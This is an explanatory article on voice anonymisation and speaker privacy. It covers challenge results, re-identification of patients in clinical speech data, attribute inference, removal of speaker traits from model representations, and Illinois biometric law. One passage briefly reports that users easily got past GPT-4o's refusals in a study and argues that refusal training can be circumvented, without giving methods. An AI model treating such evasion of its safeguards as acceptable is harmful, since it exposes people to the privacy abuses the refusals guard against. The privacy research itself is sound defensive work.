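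The parts of a recording that the software keeps can still identify the speaker. The lists of numbers describing her speech sounds may contain traces of her accent and vocal tract, and the pitch curve preserves her intonation. Some systems reduce these traces by replacing each list with the nearest entry in a fixed catalogue, so that two people's slightly different "ah" sounds become the same entry. Others replace each frame of hidden states from the speech model WavLM with the average of the four most similar frames from another person's speech. The strictest approach transcribes the recording with Whisper and has a speech synthesiser read the text aloud, which removes everything except the words.

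An older method, named after the McAdams coefficient, needs no trained network. It shifts the formants, or resonances, of the voice. For a recording with 16,000 measurements a second, it converts each formant's frequency f into an angle and raises the angle to a power α:

φ = 2πf / 16,000, φ′ = φ^α

With α at 0.8, a formant at 500 hertz moves up to about 690, and one at 3,500 moves down to about 3,280. The contest's version uses a new α between 0.5 and 0.9 for each clip.

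### An attacker with the same software

The contest organisers assume the attacker has a copy of the anonymisation software and several recordings of each person of interest. The attacker disguises those recordings so that they resemble the clips whose speakers he wants to identify. He also disguises 104,014 clips by 921 other people and trains a speaker-recognition network on them, so the network learns to rely on whatever survives the disguise. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker concludes both clips come from the same person.

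A strict threshold misses many true matches, and a loose one accepts many false ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold θ where the two rates are the same:

EER = P_false match(θ) = P_miss(θ)

The 2024 test contained 997 pairs of clips from the same person and 20,653 pairs from different people. Without disguise, the EER was 4.6 percent, so the attacker would miss about 46 of the same-person pairs and wrongly match about 950 of the different-person pairs. A perfect disguise would give an EER of 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

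The 4.6 percent is the average of two very different results, 0.4 percent for men and 8.8 percent for women. One of the disguises protected women much better than men, with an EER of 34 percent for women and 20 percent for men.

### Results from 2024 and a stronger attacker in 2026

In the 2024 contest, 13 teams submitted 36 systems. The organisers measured how well each system preserved words by running a speech recogniser on the disguised clips. To measure emotion, they used a classifier that labelled acted recordings from the IEMOCAP dataset as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The emotion score is the percentage of clips the classifier labelled correctly for each emotion, averaged over the four emotions. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

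| Disguise | EER (%) | Word error rate (%) | Emotion score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71 |
| Blend of several other speakers' WavLM frames, with emotion features added | 34.5 | 2.4 | 61 |
| Neural audio codec with a partly random voice | 40.4 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Random choice, for each clip, between replacing WavLM frames and transcribing and rereading | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Transcribing and rereading every clip | 49.5 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

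Every disguise in the table preserved the words, but it was mostly the weaker ones that preserved emotion. Transcribing the speech and rereading it hid the speaker almost perfectly, but the classifier then recognised almost none of the sad clips as sad. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes near-perfect anonymity with lost emotion as a recurring result.

The codec system seems to protect privacy while preserving emotion, but its team didn't follow the rules for disguising the attacker's training clips, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER. The random mixture scored 41.3 percent, but systems that only replaced WavLM frames typically scored no higher than 10 percent, so some users' clips probably got far less protection than the average suggests.

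The organisers made the attacker stronger for 2026. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that trains first on about 9,000 hours of speech with artificially changed voices, then on clips from the system under attack. The test also includes pairs of one man and one woman, because an attacker wouldn't know whether the disguise had changed the speaker's sex. Teams had until 30 June to submit their results, which the organisers planned to present at a workshop in Sydney.

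The highest EERs among the organisers' example systems fell under the new test. In 2024, four of the six systems had an EER above 20 percent, and two were above 30. Under the 2026 test, the best of the four kept for English scored 21.3 percent. The McAdams method scored 4.7 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for undisguised speech, and raised the word error rate from 1.8 to 10.0 percent. According to *LiveAnon* (2026), EERs from the two contests are not directly comparable. Still, the published scores depend heavily on the attacker, and a future attacker could be even stronger.

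The 2026 contest covers French, Spanish and German as well as English. An example system that transcribes speech and reads the transcript aloud had an average EER of 40.5 percent across the four languages. But its word error rate was 22.0 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the original recordings, and in German its word error rate was 31.3 percent. The system's EER in English was 22.7 percent, about half that in each of the other languages, so a disguise that works in one language may be much weaker in another.

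### Finding one patient among 2,742 speakers

An EER doesn't directly measure how easily someone could find a particular patient. Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy*, calculated this for recordings of 2,742 German speakers, about half of whom had a speech or voice disorder, such as dysarthria or the effects of a cleft lip and palate. They disguised the voices with the McAdams method, choosing α at random between 0.75 and 0.90, which raised the EER from 4.02 to 32.77 percent.

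Suppose a hospital publishes one recording of each person, and an attacker has another recording of one patient. He compares it with all the published recordings. At the EER threshold, each of the 2,741 other people has a 4.02 percent chance of being accepted as a match, so the number of false matches is

2,741 × 0.0402 ≈ 110

After the disguise it is

2,741 × 0.3277 ≈ 898

The software also now leaves the true match off the list about a third of the time. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues consider this anonymity sufficient because checking so many recordings by hand is impractical. They reach a different conclusion for small collections. Among the 78 people with a voice disorder called dysphonia, false matches rise only from about 2 to 30, which someone could check by hand. They therefore recommend publishing recordings in large sets.

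The calculation treats all 898 matches as equally likely, but an attacker can sort them by score. If the scores of true and false pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, the right recording would come first about half the time without the disguise and about once in 165 searches (0.6 percent) with it. An attacker could achieve this by taking the top match from an automatic search, without checking any recordings.

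Two disguises with the same EER can differ in how often a search ranks the right person first, because real scores need not follow bell curves. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems that disguise speech as it streams. With one speaker recogniser, two of the systems had almost the same EER, about 34 percent. For one of them, the right person came first in 12.3 percent of searches and was among the first 50 candidates in 45 percent. For the other, the right person came first in 3.0 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent by guessing. The best of the five had an EER close to 50 percent and put the right person first in only 0.7 percent of searches. The recognisers had not been trained on disguised speech, so an attacker who had the disguising software and could train on its output might do better.

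Several recordings of the same person also help an attacker. If the errors on ten disguised clips were independent, averaging the scores would reduce an EER of 32.77 percent to about 8 percent under the same bell-curve assumption. The real gain would be smaller, because a disguise that hides a voice well in one clip probably hides it well in the others. Knowing the speaker's age, sex or dialect could also shorten the list, and medical collections often include such details.

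The most serious omission is an attacker who knows the method. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this case separately by training a speaker recogniser on speech disguised by the same method. The EER for disguised recordings was 7.1 percent for dysarthria and 12.0 percent for cleft lip and palate, with the other two disorders in between. If those rates applied to the whole collection, a search would leave between 194 and 329 false matches instead of 898. The same method gave almost no protection against the attacker in the 2026 contest, so the 32.77 percent figure applies only to attackers who haven't prepared.

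### Larger searches and different speaking tasks

Some hospitals share recordings with the names removed but the voices unchanged, because disguising the voices could hide signs of illness. Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, examined how easily someone could identify patients in such a collection. They considered an attacker who gathers recordings of named speakers from a source such as YouTube and compares them with every recording the hospital has shared.

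An attacker who makes millions of comparisons wouldn't use the EER threshold, since even a small error rate would produce too many false matches. Wiepert and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold that accepted fewer than one false pair in a million. They tested it on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube, and put five people in both the named and the unnamed sets.

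As the search grew from about 100,000 to 6 million comparisons, the average number of false matches rose from 0.04 to 2.84, while the number of true matches stayed at about two of a possible five. In the largest search, the attacker would typically get about five names, two of them correct. Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk appears small, but the list would still include two of the five people the attacker could have found. Their recogniser had already trained on VoxCeleb, which may have made it better at finding these speakers than it would be at finding strangers.

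The low overlap is an assumption about whose recordings the attacker has. When everyone in the unnamed set also appeared in the named set, there was less than one false match for every hundred true ones, even in the largest search. A person scraping videos would probably have recordings of few of a hospital's patients, but a health insurer that records its customers' calls could have recordings of many of them.

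The researchers also tested recordings of 941 people from speech examinations at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. In each search, the attacker had named recordings of up to 500 people and tried to match them with recordings of 55 unnamed people, five of whom were in both sets. The table gives the number of false matches for each true match, so lower numbers mean greater risk to patients.

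| What the patient says | Attacker has people repeating sentences | Attacker has people doing the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Repeated single words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh", repeated | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| One syllable, repeated quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| A held "aaah" | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A recording of a held vowel is very hard to match to the same person's ordinary speech, so it is one of the safer recordings to publish if an attacker has only interviews with that person. But it is easy to match to another held vowel by the same speaker, so two hospitals that each publish such recordings could expose a patient who visited both, even if neither set is risky by itself.

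Pooling all of a patient's recordings gave 2.56 false matches per true match, more than using sentences alone. The pool mixed sentences with held vowels and rapid syllables, which an attacker could leave out, so this result doesn't show that extra recordings are harmless.

### Traits that remain after the voice has changed

The usual tests ask whether software can match two voices, but a speaker's traits can also narrow the search. Information theory measures this in bits. Learning a trait that a share p of people have gives

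−log₂ p

bits of information. A trait that half of people share gives one bit, and a trait shared by one in 32 gives five. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Narrowing a speaker down to about a thousand people, as in Bäckström's imagined privacy notice, takes about 23.

In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman and colleagues built profiles from sex, three age groups, 29 accents (approximated by nationality) and six types of profession, which allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 combinations. If all were equally common, a profile would supply about 10 bits of identifying information. Nearly 8 million people worldwide would share each profile, but it could be enough to pick out one employee in a firm of a thousand. In practice a profile supplies less information on average, because some combinations are much more common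 than others.

Inference errors also reduce the information. For two equally common sexes, a classifier that is right with probability a supplies

1 + a·log₂ a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

bits, assuming that it is equally accurate for both. The classifier in the study was right 99 percent of the time on undisguised speech, which is worth 0.92 bits. After the McAdams disguise it was right 80 percent of the time, which is worth only 0.28 bits. A classifier that is right half the time supplies nothing.

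Yet errors don't protect everyone. The researchers used recordings of 72 celebrities, 38.9 percent of whom had a combination of true traits that nobody else in the group shared. When software inferred the traits from many recordings of each person, that share fell to 31.9 percent. However, the share whose profile matched fewer than four other people rose slightly, from 65.3 to 68.1 percent, because a mistake can move someone from a common group into a rare one. With a single clip per person, two of the four disguises they tried left about as many people with unique profiles as no disguise did.

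An attacker can't identify a speaker by comparing a profile that contains a mistake with the speaker's true traits. But if the profile is unique and the software makes the same mistake in two recordings, the attacker can use it to link them. For example, a classifier might take a low-voiced woman for a man in every recording, and the attacker could follow her without learning her sex. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson therefore argue in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that tests should measure both the consistency and the accuracy of inferred traits.

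The researchers tried such an attack with one clip of each celebrity. They inferred a profile from each clip and looked for the same profile among those inferred from undisguised recordings of named people, choosing at random if several matched. They found the right person 33 percent of the time for undisguised clips and 18 to 29 percent of the time for disguised ones, depending on the method. Random guessing would succeed 1.4 percent of the time. The attacker had no copy of the anonymisation software, and an attacker with a copy might do better.

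These success rates may be too high. When the researchers matched clips with people's true traits instead, they reported a success rate of 38 percent for one disguise. Such a match requires all four inferred traits to be right, so the rate should not exceed 26 percent, which is how often the classifier got the profession right for that disguise. The calculation may leave out clips whose profile matched nobody, which would inflate the other rates too. The study supports the view that traits can single people out after anonymisation, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen, especially in a group much larger than 72.

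### What a disguise has to keep

People recognise a sad or angry voice partly by its pitch, loudness and timing, which also help identify the speaker. Two of the 2026 contest's example systems transcribe the words and synthesise a new voice, but one also copies a modified version of the original pitch, loudness and timing. That system hid speakers' identities much less well, with an average EER of 11.8 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the system that generates these features from the text alone. It preserved emotion only slightly better, scoring 29.0 percent compared with 24.8 percent.

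Better designs can preserve more of a speaker's traits, as the 2024 results show, but Rahman and colleagues point out that any preserved trait can become part of a profile. A call centre that wants to know whether callers are angry must accept some of that risk. It could reduce the risk by labelling the emotion on the caller's device and sending only the label and a disguised recording, although a wrong label would then be hard to correct.

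The conflict is sharper for clinical recordings. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues passed speech through a vocoder without deliberately changing anything. This alone raised the EER for people with a cleft lip and palate from 7.0 to 23.5 percent and lowered the AUC for detecting the condition from 96.4 to 90.5 percent. The vocoder was trained on healthy English speakers, so it may have smoothed away some of what makes these patients' speech distinctive.

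The McAdams method appeared to do much less damage. Across all the disorders, the AUC fell only from 97.1 to 96.1 percent. But the healthy adults were 24 years old on average, while the patients in each adult group averaged about 60. A classifier could separate them partly by age, and a disguise that preserves signs of age would then seem to preserve signs of illness. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few healthy adults to balance the ages.

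Their smaller Spanish test avoids this problem because its 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people were matched by age and sex. The disguise did more harm in this test. The researchers used measurements of speech to predict how long people could hold a sound, and the correlation used to score the predictions fell from 0.71 to 0.42, or to 0.57 with α fixed at 0.8 for everyone. Earlier tests showed how easily a detector can pick up something other than illness, so a hospital would need to check that a disguise preserves the sign of illness as well as the detector's score.

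ICT&health's *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* (2026) reports on researchers who think no single disguise can solve this problem, because the features that reveal illness are closely tied to those that identify the patient. They propose combining protections. Software could generate several altered versions of each recording that keep the clinical signs, and hospitals could train a shared model without gathering their recordings in one place. The altered versions would still need testing against an informed attacker, particularly because a person might be easier to recognise from several clips than from one.

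If an assistant needs only the words, its maker can avoid this trade-off. The phone could transcribe the request and convert the transcript to synthetic speech, which hides the speaker's voice almost completely. The phone could just as well send the text. Either way, the speaker's phrasing would remain, along with any name or address she mentions.

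## Removing speaker traits inside the model or keeping the audio from it

A disguise alters the recording before any model processes it. Engineers can instead remove a trait from the speech encoder's hidden states, so that neither the later parts of the system nor a company that receives those states can recover it. They can also choose a design in which the language model never receives the audio.

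Information theory gives an exact definition of complete removal. Chhaglani writes the amount of leaked information as

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

where Z is the hidden state, S is the trait, H(S) is the uncertainty about the trait beforehand, and H(S | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has Z. Removal is complete when I(Z; S) is zero. Researchers can't calculate this reliably for lists of thousands of numbers, so they train a classifier on the hidden states and measure its accuracy. A classifier that succeeds proves that the information is there. One that fails proves much less, because a classifier with a different design or more training data might succeed.

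### Training the encoder against a speaker classifier

Yeh and colleagues used adversarial training to stop a depression model from relying on who was speaking. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, had already tested whether the method protects privacy. They considered a service in which the user's device runs the speech encoder and sends the hidden states, instead of the recording, to the cloud, where decoders turn them into text. The company running the service could still try to identify the speaker from the hidden states.

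The researchers attached a speaker-identification network to the encoder's output. As in the depression model, they trained the encoder to make that network fail while still doing its main task, here transcription. A weight, α, sets how much hiding the speaker's identity counts in the encoder's training. Gradient reversal trains both networks at once by calculating how each number in the encoder should change to help the speaker network, then flipping the sign of that change.

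The speaker network was trained to identify 251 people from LibriSpeech. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the speaker network for five more rounds, so that a low score wouldn't just mean it hadn't adapted to the encoder's latest changes. They also trained a separate speaker-matching system on the hidden states and tested it on 29 people who were in neither system's training data.

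| | Standard sound measurements | Encoder trained only to transcribe (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known speakers named correctly (%) | 93.1 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Equal error rate, new speakers (%) | 5.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Word error rate (%) | – | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Adversarial training appeared to remove nearly all speaker information when tested on the 251 known speakers, where random guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time. But the equal error rate on new speakers fell from 23.1 to 19.6 percent, so matching their voices became slightly easier, for both men and women. Ordinary transcription training had protected privacy far more, raising the rate from 5.7 to 23.1 percent.

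Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the speaker network may have been too small or trained on too few people, and that naming known people is a different task from matching unknown ones. The speaker network also learned from only 97 hours of speech, while the matching system learned from almost 1,400, including copies with added noise and echo. The encoder learned to defeat the weaker speaker network, but the matching system could still use the speaker information that remained.

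Other researchers have tried the method many times on speech recognisers. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on voice disguises, describes another early test in which the method made speakers only very slightly harder to link and transcription slightly worse.

### Deleting the directions that separate speakers

Self-supervised models represent words and speakers along largely separate directions, so engineers can try deleting the speaker directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, averaged all the frames from each speaker and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those averages differ. They then removed each direction v from every frame z:

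z′ = z − (zᵀv)v

The term zᵀv measures how far z extends along v, so subtracting that much of v from z leaves nothing in that direction. For example, if v points along the first of two coordinates, the frame (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The researchers tested the method on models that learn by predicting the next stretch of an audiobook. In the largest model, a linear probe given a single 10-millisecond frame identified which of 40 people was speaking 99.6 percent of the time. After the researchers deleted 40 directions calculated from those same people, accuracy fell to 17.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Accuracy at identifying speech sounds fell only from 74.8 to 74.6 percent.

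A company can't calculate the directions from the voices of future users. When Liu and colleagues calculated them from 251 other people's voices, the probe still identified the speaker from a single frame 34.5 percent of the time, nearly 14 times as often as guessing would. A second of speech contains a hundred frames, so an attacker who combined them would probably do better. Deleting further directions after the first 50 or so of the 512 made the speaker only slightly harder to identify, and it made speech sounds harder to tell apart.

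The researchers deleted the number of directions that made speech sounds easiest to compare across speakers. Deleting more might be justified for privacy. But a simpler method, subtracting the clip's average from every frame, hid the new speakers slightly better than their own method (31.0 percent accuracy).

The method deletes only the directions between speakers' averages, so a classifier could still detect differences that don't show up in those averages. For example, two people's frames can have the same average even if one person's frames vary more widely, or if one says "ee" in an unusual way and offsets this on other vowels. Geometry is also an imperfect guide to what a probe can read. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), a follow-up that covered more models, geometric measures were better at predicting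 a probe's accuracy on speech sounds than its accuracy on speakers.

In tonal languages, deleting the speaker directions may also remove more information about the words, because the directions for tone overlap somewhat with those for the speaker. Gubian and colleagues found the least overlap when a model had trained on the tonal language it was processing, so a company that used an English model for Mandarin speech could lose more of that information.

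### Erasing a trait from linear probes

Linear concept erasure can target any trait for which a researcher has labels. It relies on the fact that if calm and angry speakers, for example, have the same average hidden state, a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than give every clip the same probability of being angry. A method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

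Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two calm clips are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two angry ones are at (3, 3) and (3, −3). The calm average is (1, 0) and the angry average is (3, 0), and the first number separates the groups perfectly. LEACE replaces that number in every clip with its overall average, 2. The calm clips move to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the angry ones to (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both averages are now (2, 0), so a linear probe trained on these four clips gives each a 50 percent chance of being angry.

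The emotion can still be recovered from the second number, which is small for calm clips and large, in either direction, for angry ones. That number might record whether the pitch is rising or falling, with angry speakers swinging further both ways. Squaring it gives 1, 1, 9 and 9, so any threshold between 1 and 9 sorts all four clips correctly, and a small neural network could learn this rule. Even a linear rule with its threshold set by hand at 2 could get three of the four right, because LEACE's guarantee covers the probabilities that a probe learns to give, not every possible dividing line.

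Erasure can also damage information a model needs. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa applied LEACE inside two end-to-end models, at nine layers at once so that later layers couldn't rebuild what he had deleted. Removing pitch and loudness, which took out only two directions, barely changed Ultravox's emotion score but lowered its scores on tasks that depend on the words. Accuracy fell from 82.9 to 70.0 percent on sorting news stories and from 70.4 to 50.8 percent on commonsense questions. Deleting 159 random directions did less harm, leaving accuracy at 78.9 and 58.6 percent.

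In Qwen2-Audio, the same deletion made the words harder to read from the hidden states, so pitch and loudness must share some directions with the text. The voices in these word tasks were synthetic, which may have exaggerated the damage. Billa also notes that linear probes and LEACE both miss anything a model encodes nonlinearly, so a linear probe can't reveal what LEACE has left behind.

### Stages of a voice assistant

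An assistant processes speech in several stages, and removing a trait at one of them may not be enough. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) measured what a classifier could infer about demographic traits and emotion at different stages of systems that join speech processing to a language model. They then masked chosen traits. How much leaked and how well the masking worked both depended on the stage and the trait. So a company that shows it has hidden emotion in the encoder's output hasn't shown that it has hidden age, or that emotion is hidden in later layers.

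Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, looked for speakers' identities inside voice assistants that can listen while talking. Such a model updates its hidden states throughout a conversation. The researchers trained a speaker-matching network on the language model's hidden states, testing Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and their own version of SALM-Duplex.

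| Model and type of encoder | Equal error rate, unprotected (%) | Equal error rate, voice disguised (%) | Seconds to first reply, before and after | Reply quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, speech tokens | 6.4 | 36.9 | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| SALM-Duplex, speech tokens | 11.2 | 41.0 | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.39 |
| SALM-Duplex, encoder first trained to transcribe | 28.5 | 34.6 | 0.68, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.55 |

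Reply quality is a score for how close the model's text replies are in meaning to reference answers.

Speech tokens are entries from a fixed catalogue that stand for short stretches of sound. Despite this limited set of codes, the models that used tokens leaked the most about speakers' identity. Their developers had trained the tokenisers to reproduce the original recording closely, which requires preserving the speaker's voice. The encoder first trained to transcribe passed on much less about identity, even though it produces continuous numbers.

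Other kinds of speech token may leak less about the speaker. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes tokens built to reproduce sound from units derived from self-supervised models, and notes that the latter work better for speech recognition. Kuzmin and colleagues didn't test the self-supervised units.

For Moshi and the transcription-trained encoder, the researchers disguised the recording before the assistant received it. For the token version of SALM-Duplex, they changed the voice within the tokens, so the language model never received the original. This gave the best protection, at 41.0 percent. The paper reports a 7 to 22 percent loss in text reply quality, but it compares each system with the same encoder on undisguised speech. Compared with SALM-Duplex using its original encoder, the best-protected version's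 score was 0.39 instead of 0.59 for text replies and 0.20 instead of 0.50 for spoken ones. Its rate of successful turn-taking was also lower, at 68 percent instead of 97 percent.

Protection weakened as conversations went on. On a scale where 1 means an attacker can't link a speaker's recordings, the best-protected system's score fell from 0.90 to 0.78 over ten turns, and disguised Moshi's fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Without disguise, privacy collapsed within the first few turns. The privacy tests used audiobook recordings rather than real conversations, and the researchers expect a more sophisticated attacker to identify more speakers than theirs did.

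### Sound squeezed into text tokens

Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built a system to test how much of a speaker's voice gets through to a language model that accepts only text tokens, the pieces of words it was built to process. The system connects Whisper's encoder to a Qwen language model through a bridge that can output only blends of the language model's own text tokens.

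For each 80 milliseconds of sound, the bridge scores all 152,064 entries in the vocabulary, keeps the best 16 and averages the lists of numbers that represent them:

e = Σ α_v E_v

Here E_v is the fixed list of numbers for token v, and the 16 weights α_v are positive and add up to 1. In practice the weights were nearly equal, so most of the information was in which tokens the bridge chose and their order.

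The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognise emotion from counts of the 1,000 most common tokens in each recording, without the weights or the token order. On speakers it hadn't trained on, the probe was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for a probe given Whisper's averaged hidden states and 23.7 percent for always giving the most common emotion. The probe given token counts did better than the one given Whisper states in all ten random divisions of the speakers.

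A person couldn't read the emotion from the chosen tokens. A word for an emotion appeared among the 16 in only 0.08 percent of frames. The most common choices included "CSS", "foundation" and "repeat", along with fragments of Chinese words, and each appeared in nearly every recording. Training had turned the vocabulary into a code with a large capacity. Choosing 16 entries from 152,064 allows about 2²³¹ combinations per frame, or roughly 2,900 bits a second, while three spoken words a second, each a single entry, would carry about 52. The system uses only a small part of this capacity, since 43 tokens make up half of its choices, but its output is still far from a transcript.

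The tokens can't contain more about emotion than the Whisper states the bridge calculates them from. They scored higher because Hsu and colleagues had trained the bridge on more than 53,000 recordings labelled by emotion, which put the information in a form that a simple probe can read. A bridge trained only to transcribe might reveal less. The researchers also didn't separate speakers when they divided the recordings for training the bridge, so it had probably already processed other clips by the same people, most of them actors. The result shows that a text vocabulary doesn't by itself keep emotion out. An ordinary transcript keeps out much more of it because it contains only the speaker's words in order.

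### Giving the model only what the task needs

Tests of GPT-4o by He and colleagues showed how easily a user can get past its refusals. Their paper *The Model Hears You* argues that a language model should receive sound only when its task requires it. It applies the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. A PDF reader doesn't need the microphone, for example, and a bank teller who can see a customer's balance may not be allowed to see the credit history.

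To apply this principle to a voice assistant, a developer first asks whether the words are enough. They usually are for an assistant that carries out spoken commands, so it can be a cascade. If they aren't, the developer asks which parts of the sound the task needs. A pronunciation tutor needs to know how a learner forms each sound and places the stress, but not who the learner is. He and colleagues suggest disguising the voices in training data so that a model never learns to connect a voice with a name, or removing selected features from the sound before the language model receives it.

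A developer can build a cascade from existing parts. Building a tutor that keeps pronunciation but hides identity is much harder, because it would depend on removal methods that have left speaker traits readable in tests. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well these methods would work in audio language models.

Training a model to refuse improper requests may be simpler than removing speaker traits or withholding the audio, but He and colleagues argue that users can still get around such training. Refusals also do nothing when a voice affects a decision that doesn't mention it. Models infer private traits from photographs too, but speech is easier to replace. A transcript leaves out the voice and often keeps what the task needs, while a written description of a picture loses much more. People can also switch off a camera, but they can't talk to an assistant without using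 their voice.

A transcript loses tone. Billa tested whether that matters on 690 television clips that were either sarcastic or sincere. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which receives the sound, was right 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for the best cascade. But on the emotions in *Friends*, Gemini scored 51.9 percent and the cascade 51.8, neither much better than always answering "neutral", which would be right for about 48 percent of those clips. Newer systems make more use of the voice, and in some cases a good answer depends on it, as when a child asks how many sleeping pills to take. A cascade could pass on a single label, such as "probably a child", without the rest of the sound, but a wrong label would mislead the language model.

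Direct access to sound doesn't necessarily make an assistant more reliable. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, his main cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on tasks that depend on the words. The end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Gemini was 2.0 points better than the cascade at judging whether a sentence was positive in quiet recordings, but 5.6 points worse in noise.

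The case for end-to-end systems is stronger when replies must come at conversational speed. A cascade must finish some of its transcription before it can reply, and a plain transcript doesn't show that someone's voice is trailing off or that they are about to interrupt. Billa argues that cascades are faster and cheaper for tasks that depend only on words, but his experiments measured accuracy, not speed. A user practising a conversation in a foreign language would probably notice a short delay, though one setting a timer may not.

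Accessibility is harder to judge. If a recogniser misunderstands someone with dysarthria, the language model in a cascade receives only the wrong words, whereas an end-to-end model might still work out the meaning from the sound. That could justify giving some users' assistants more access to the audio. But end-to-end systems also work poorly for some speakers, as the accent tests of OpenAI's and Google's systems showed.

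Least privilege also does nothing about what the words reveal, so a company can still build a profile from the transcript.

### What leaves the device

A company that runs a cascade in the cloud still gets the recording unless the phone transcribes the request and sends only the text. Text exposes less of the voice than speech tokens made for reproducing sound, which can be nearly as useful as the recording for matching voices.

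Sending hidden states, as Srivastava and colleagues proposed, falls between the two. Their encoder, trained only to transcribe, made voices considerably harder to match but far from anonymous. It also needed a lot of computing power, taking 17.6 seconds in 2019 to process ten seconds of speech on a 40-core processor, although a graphics chip did it in about 0.15 seconds. Phones have become faster since then, but the Whisper encoder that Hsu and colleagues used is almost five times as large.

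Partial processing on the device protects less. Some devices that listen for household events filter the sound or cut out speech before sending anything. *FeatureSense* (2025) tested several such filters on Common Voice recordings and found that classifiers could still infer traits such as age and sex from the output. Making speech unintelligible doesn't necessarily remove the pitch and formants that carry those traits.

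A company can also keep the recordings on users' phones and still learn from them. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's speech and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) found that an attacker could infer age, accent, emotion and dysarthria from these changes with better-than-chance accuracy, particularly when the model was Whisper. Age and accent were the most exposed.

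The paper suggests that leakage is greatest for voices that the original training data covered poorly. A model needs little adjustment for an accent it already handles well, but an unfamiliar accent may change it more and in a more distinctive way. When the researchers first trained the model on a small, varied sample of accented speech, the attack became much less effective for the accents in that sample. Sex was harder to infer, possibly because the original training data contained plenty of speech from both men and women.

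## What the law requires of companies that process voices

A company that receives a recording, a set of hidden states or a voiceprint takes on legal duties. Most of the relevant privacy laws predate end-to-end assistants, so courts and regulators have to decide how categories such as "voiceprint" and "health data" apply to the numbers inside a speech model. Some rules depend on what the data could reveal, and others on what the company plans to do with it.

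### When a list of numbers becomes a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, lists a "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier, alongside fingerprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, but doesn't define the word. The Act also covers information based on such an identifier and "used to identify an individual", however a company has converted or stored it.

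Before collecting data, a company must tell people in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data, and it needs consent to disclose them. A person can sue without proving financial loss and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

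BIPA protects a voice only as a means of identifying someone. Its definition of an identifier excludes "demographic data", physical descriptions such as height and weight, and information captured from a patient in a health care setting. A company could therefore use software to label every caller's age or accent without breaching BIPA, provided it kept nothing that could identify the caller. BIPA also exempts banks that are subject to federal financial privacy law.

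The leading case on whether data count as an identifier concerned faces. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued over the "face signatures" that Meta had computed from his friends' photos. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Meta because the signatures could not be used to identify anyone. But it also agreed that the Act applies to a company that could identify a person from its data, even if it never does.

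Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, is testing that principle on voices in a lawsuit she filed against Meta in 2023. She alleges that the company took her voiceprint when she dictated messages, sent voice messages and made calls on Messenger. In February 2024, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case, *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), but let Delgado's claims about consent and retention proceed.

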